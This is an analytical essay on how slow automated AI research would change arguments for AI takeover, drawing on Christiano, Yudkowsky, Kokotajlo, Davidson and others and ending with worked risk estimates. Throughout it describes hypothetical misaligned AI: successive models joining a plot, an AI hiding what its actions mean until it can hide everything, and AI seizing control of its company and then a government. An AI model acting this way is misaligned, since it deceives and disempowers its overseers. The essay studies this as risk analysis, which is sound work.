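Automated research could be slow in several ways. AI might stay near human level for decades, it might take ten or twenty years to reach superintelligence, or automation might make progress two or three times as fast but no faster. In a takeover argument, rapid research can explain AI's power to win, the shortage of time, the decisive lead, and the reason to remove people from oversight. The kind of slowness determines which of these the argument can no longer explain.

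### AI near human level for decades

Suppose AI learns to do most research about as well as a skilled person, but further improvements are so hard to find that no system is much better by 2050. No superintelligence exists to design weapons that nobody can resist. The first company to reach human level doesn't keep a decisive lead, because its rivals catch up while it is stuck. People have decades to study systems that change slowly, so a method that detects deception in one model will probably still work on the next.

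Companies would still hand over research and much other work to AI if it were cheaper than people. Takeover could then come from a huge population of AI copies, as in Karnofsky's scenario, or from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Both would have longer to develop, since AI could spread through power grids, banks and armies over thirty years instead of three.

The long wait is a problem for Karnofsky's argument. If a company replaces its models every year, the plot needs new members every year, and the developers study each set before training the next. If each new model has a 90% chance of joining the plot, the chance that the plot survives twenty replacements is about 12% (0.9^20). The 90% figure is invented, and the copies might strike much earlier. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require a conspiracy, so it seems the more plausible danger if AI stays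 at this level for a long time.

### Superintelligence after ten or twenty years

If superintelligence arrives late, AI would still eventually be powerful enough to take over. But people would have ten or twenty years to fix misalignment, so the argument needs a reason other than lack of time for why they would fail.

One reason is that slow AI research may also mean slow safety research. How slow depends on the bottleneck. If it is compute for experiments, safety research might slow less than capabilities research, because some safety experiments, such as those in the trial by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, need very little compute. If it is AI's poor judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, safety research might slow more, because a computer can check few of its results. Twenty years would then bring less progress on safety than one might expect.

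The world would also be different by the time superintelligence arrived. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum post, points out that in a slow transition AI becomes a major part of life long before it is superhuman, so everything is "already really weird" before there is a risk of extinction. People would have years of experience with AI and better defences, but a superintelligence would also have more to seize. One built in 2028 might have to find people to do physical work for it, while one built in 2045 might find robots, drones and power stations that software already runs. The post concludes that a slow transition isn't unambiguously safer but is more likely to go well overall, which seems right.

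### Two or three times as fast, and no faster

METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the old pace, fits this case so far. Whether that pace counts as slow depends on how far superintelligence is beyond human-level AI. If the gap is six years of progress at the old pace, doubling the pace closes it in three years and tripling closes it in two, so the acceleration premise would be true without an intelligence explosion. If the gap is thirty years, the same speedups close it in fifteen or ten years.

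Paul Christiano thinks the distance could be short. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He also saw no evidence that progress would slow down by itself in that time. At twice the pace of 2018 to 2026, the next four years would bring as much progress as those eight did. That progress would start from a much higher level, though, and nobody knows how far above the best humans it would take AI.

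At this pace, an argument for takeover can mostly no longer rely on one company gaining a decisive lead. If two rivals both progress three times as fast as before, a three-month lead is worth only nine months of ordinary progress. Companies would also be less short of time to solve safety problems. If a company needed six months to work out why a model had deceived its testers, AI would advance by a year or a year and a half of ordinary progress in the meantime, so the diagnosis might still apply to the newest model. Oversight could erode just as much as in an intelligence explosion, because companies would have the same reasons to hand the work over to AI.

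### Why a slow transition might be much safer

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued for what he called a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This would still be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

Christiano argued in an essay that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy and military power. If he is right, superintelligence arrives in a world that has already had to deal with very powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later went through the essay passage by passage.

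Slow automated research could make a takeover harder in three ways. First, people could learn from failures they survive. If an AI system that manages a bank's payments steals ten million dollars, the bank, its insurer and its regulator all have reasons to find out how, and the next system will face new checks. Second, several rival developers would have AI of similar strength, so a system that tried to seize control would face opponents almost as capable as itself, unless they joined it. Third, institutions could adapt. Forethought worries about rapid research partly because it would require hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction and the moral status of digital beings. At an ordinary pace, governments could make more of these decisions one at a time.

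The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adaptation of this kind because they regard AI as a "normal technology". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their paper, Narayanan separates the invention of a new method from the products that use it, their early adoption, and later changes in how people live and work. Language models are an invention, a code editor that uses one is a product, and individuals making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model still has to connect it to patient records, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

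This is mainly an argument about how fast people adopt AI. It works well against Karnofsky and Critch, whose scenarios need AI to run much of the economy. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner or Yudkowsky and Soares, because an AI that takes over from inside the company that built it doesn't need hospitals and other institutions to adopt it first. Slow adoption could be dangerous if research were fast, since institutions would have had little practice with AI when superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky expects something like this, and told Christiano that he thinks economic growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

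*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, when those effects may be gradual only at first. The reply also rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Both objections are fair, but even a gradual beginning gives people some of the experience they would miss in an intelligence explosion.

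### Whether people would use the time

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano is that gradual progress can have abrupt effects, as he later argued in his book with Soares. In his example, an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean does nothing suspicious, because people would catch it. Only hours later, developers might build an AI that can hide everything, and it would not have that reason to hold back.

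He also points out that an early version of a technology can contain most of the ideas in the later version but have almost none of its effects. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, didn't fly 80% as well as the aeroplane that worked. An economy might therefore get little warning from the slightly worse AI that Christiano expects to come first.

Even clear warnings may not lead to a good response. Yudkowsky's example is Covid, when the FDA moved slowly and rich countries did not build many more vaccine factories. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will do what AI safety researchers would want. But governments also closed schools and borders within weeks, so the example doesn't suggest that they would do nothing.

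The attack on Hugging Face has already given people one serious warning about AI. Christiano discussed it in the first of his November lectures, which 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces. According to the introduction, he thinks the agents followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that they didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. People at OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble without connecting them. If research is slow, they would have years to get better at connecting such signs, rather than the months they might have if it is fast. But more time only helps if somebody is responsible for noticing the signs and has the authority to act on them.

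### Whether a leader could still pull ahead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even without an intelligence explosion, although it seems that rivals should then be able to keep up. He assumed that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast, with many companies and countries taking part. He thought that a thirty-year lead in technology would plausibly have been enough to conquer the world since the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years, and companies often have leads that long.

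He later found a serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 ideas a year, which puts the leader two years ahead. If the rival starts to discover 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about ten weeks ahead. To stay two years ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas.

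A leader that made all its own discoveries could build up secrets that fast, because its research would speed up too. But if 90% of its new ideas came from published work, its rivals would benefit from nearly everything that helped it. Kokotajlo, who wrote that his original argument was wrong, compares this to two cars with a strong wind behind them. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

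A slow transition makes a decisive lead less likely but doesn't rule one out. Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough and that such leads are reasonably common. He also suggests that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition that lasted several years. That isn't far-fetched if automated researchers do most of the work and their employers keep the results secret. He imagines the company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than by war, usually after its own AI has taken control of the company.

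### More years and more developers

A slow transition also exposes people to danger for longer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of takeover every year for thirty years. The total chance is then about 26%, which is higher than if an intelligence explosion carried a single 20% risk and then ended the danger. But if people learn enough to halve the yearly risk every five years, the thirty-year total is only about 9%. These numbers are invented, but in either case the effect of the extra years depends on how quickly people reduce the risk.

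The number of developers could grow in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $17,000 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. Thousands of groups could then train AI as capable as today's best, and some of them would be careless.

This is most dangerous if human-level AI is enough for takeover. If takeover needs superintelligence, the careless groups would be ten years behind the leading developers, whose stronger systems could help contain them. The danger would then come mainly from those developers, as it does now.

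### Growth through chips and robots

Besides software, AI could improve chip technology and increase chip production. Researchers at Forethought thought that each of these was more likely than better software to sustain accelerating progress. If they are right, someone who expects the software loop to fade should still take these slower loops seriously.

The largest of these would involve the whole physical economy. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. AI would first direct human workers, then run fully autonomous factories, and then use nanotechnology to build things at the scale of molecules. They think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

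In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One advantage of physical industry is that a factory can double production by building a copy of itself, without any new discovery, while software gets better only if somebody finds another improvement. But factories need land, metals and energy, which limits how far they can grow.

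Even if the early growth took decades, it could still transfer a lot of power to machines. A country that started with a million robots and doubled the number every year would have a billion after ten years. If each doubling took three years, it would have ten million after ten years and a billion after thirty.

An argument for takeover could rely on this industrial growth instead of an intelligence explosion. Whoever controlled the factories would eventually control far more machinery than everyone else, and a misaligned AI that ran them wouldn't need to be much smarter than people to take over. But Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, when AI has already greatly increased the supply of cognitive labor. Anyone making this argument would need to explain how the industrial explosion could start with human-level AI. This is plausible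 for the first stage, in which AI directs human workers, since human managers already do that. Autonomous factories, however, would need robots as skilled as electricians and machinists, which could take a long time to develop if research were slow.

The factories would also be hard to hide, and people could refuse to build them, though they might not want to refuse. In a forum summary of *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar argue that the incentives to build would be huge, because cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and let everyone live as comfortably as the very wealthy do now. Countries that held back might fear falling behind, and Davidson and MacAskill ask whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

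Nobody knows how likely any of this is. In the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), the physicist Damon Binder discusses his analysis of how fast such an economy could grow. The person who reposted the interview on a forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

### What researchers expect

Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought an intelligence explosion was possible, but many had technical doubts. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

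According to Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies have watched the technology improve up close. But the companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and one academic said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". So the disagreement is partly cultural, and it is hard to tell how much of it reflects better evidence. One company researcher rejected the idea that a loop of AI improving AI would suddenly start working, and expected something much more gradual.

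These interviews took place over a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

Christiano now gives much shorter timescales than most people did then. He has long been the best-known defender of a gradual transition, although Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He said takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

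Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports this accurately enough, but Christiano's wording is vaguer than the headline because he was choosing between two orders of magnitude. In the lecture that 80,000 Hours reproduces, he said that the risk can't be calculated with a quantitative model and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

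His estimate for the next year relies heavily on rapid research, since AI could hardly become superintelligent by late 2027 without it. He expects it partly because AI produced a surge of mathematical results in October 2026 that, in his view, surpassed the previous decade's. He asks what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. BetaKit reports that he considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more dependent on compute. The difference matters because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment.

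Slow research would remove most of the risk Christiano sees in the next year, but not all of the risk he sees later. He said that the risk of takeover within three years was high and that much of the danger was further off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have given much the same account in 2016, apart from the timing.

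### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also slow research by choice. Christiano thinks they should pause work on better algorithms now, because they may need to stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion and would currently find this very hard. If a company built a dangerously capable AI and delayed using it, someone might steal the model or the methods behind it. A rival or China could then carry on, and the company would feel pressure to do the same.

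An extra year or two is therefore meant to make it possible to slow down later. Companies would improve their security, so that nobody could steal a model they had decided not to use. Companies and governments would also get better at judging risks and noticing problems. None of this would align a superintelligence. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one, and that the hope is for AI to work out the solution during the intelligence explosion.

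*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the transition is more valuable than time before it. If an intelligence explosion would take AI from human level to superintelligence in a year, a year's pause beforehand gives people another year with today's models, while a year's pause halfway through doubles the time they have to work with AI that closely resembles the dangerous kind. This is a strong argument for saving some of the delay until later, but only if developers will be able to stop then. Christiano doubts that they could at present, so he wants the first pause now.

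A pause in algorithm research has another weakness if companies keep buying chips. At the growth rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a company would resume research after a two-year pause with about six times as many chips for running AI, and so with an automated workforce about six times as large. The intelligence explosion could then be faster than it would have been without the pause.

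Slow progress is also more fragile when developers have agreed to it than when ideas are hard to find. Hard-to-find ideas hold back every developer, but if an intelligence explosion is possible and developers have agreed to avoid it, one defector can start it. The acceleration premise would still be true in a paused world, so estimates of the risk there shouldn't assume it is false.

An agreement would need ways to catch defectors and decide when to stop. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI crossed them. One pointed out that the more precisely you define a limit, the less it tracks the danger. Another thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Several preferred requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

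Kokotajlo and his co-authors put transparency at the centre of *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed with Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare. In their scenario, the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research, so neither has to race for fear of what the other is doing in secret. If that worked, it would deal with the main reason companies give for not slowing down. The plan would also require rival governments to show each other work they now regard as vital to their security.

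### How much of the risk depends on an explosion

Some invented numbers illustrate the remaining disagreement. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, and the chance of takeover is 20% with an explosion and 5% without one. The total risk is then 12.5% (half of 20% plus half of 5%). If an explosion were impossible, the risk would be 5%, so 60% of the total risk depends on the possibility of an explosion.

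The result changes greatly if the 5% is wrong:

| Chance of takeover without an explosion | Total risk | Share of the risk that depends on an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 33% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |

The share of takeover risk that depends on an intelligence explosion is smaller than the share of takeovers that would happen during one, because some futures with an explosion would have ended in takeover anyway. If the risk of takeover without an explosion is 5%, futures with an explosion account for four fifths of the total risk.

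Two people can therefore agree on how likely an intelligence explosion is but disagree about how much it affects the risk of takeover. Suppose both put the risk at 20% with an explosion, but the first puts it at 5% without one and the second at 15%. Evidence that cut the chance of an explosion from 50% to 10% would nearly halve the first person's total risk estimate, from 12.5% to 6.5%, but would lower the second's only from 17.5% to 15.5%. The second person would learn more about the risk by studying Karnofsky's scenario of many AI copies, or gradual disempowerment, than by arguing about returns to research effort.

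The chance of takeover in a world without an explosion is an average over different kinds of slow progress. Suppose that in such a world there is a 30% chance that AI stays near human level, a 40% chance that superintelligence takes ten or twenty years, and a 30% chance that progress runs two or three times as fast. If the chances of takeover in these three cases are 2%, 5% and 10%, the average is 5.6%, and more than half of it comes from the last case. That case also looks most like what METR found at Anthropic, so a modest speedup deserves more attention than it usually gets in debates about whether there will be an explosion.

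Published estimates can't simply replace the invented ones. Christiano said that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, takeover would be "something like a coin flip", and he hopes the chance is much lower because they won't. His estimate of how haste affects the risk doesn't separate haste from an intelligence explosion. MacAskill attributes much of his relative optimism to expecting a smaller explosion, which suggests he would attribute a fairly high share of the risk to an explosion.

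The share also depends on the deadline. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an explosion by 2030, with the same 20% chance of takeover if it happens, but only a 1% chance of takeover by then if it doesn't. About 85% of the risk by 2030 then depends on the explosion. Over a century, the slower routes have far longer to work, so the share could be much lower.
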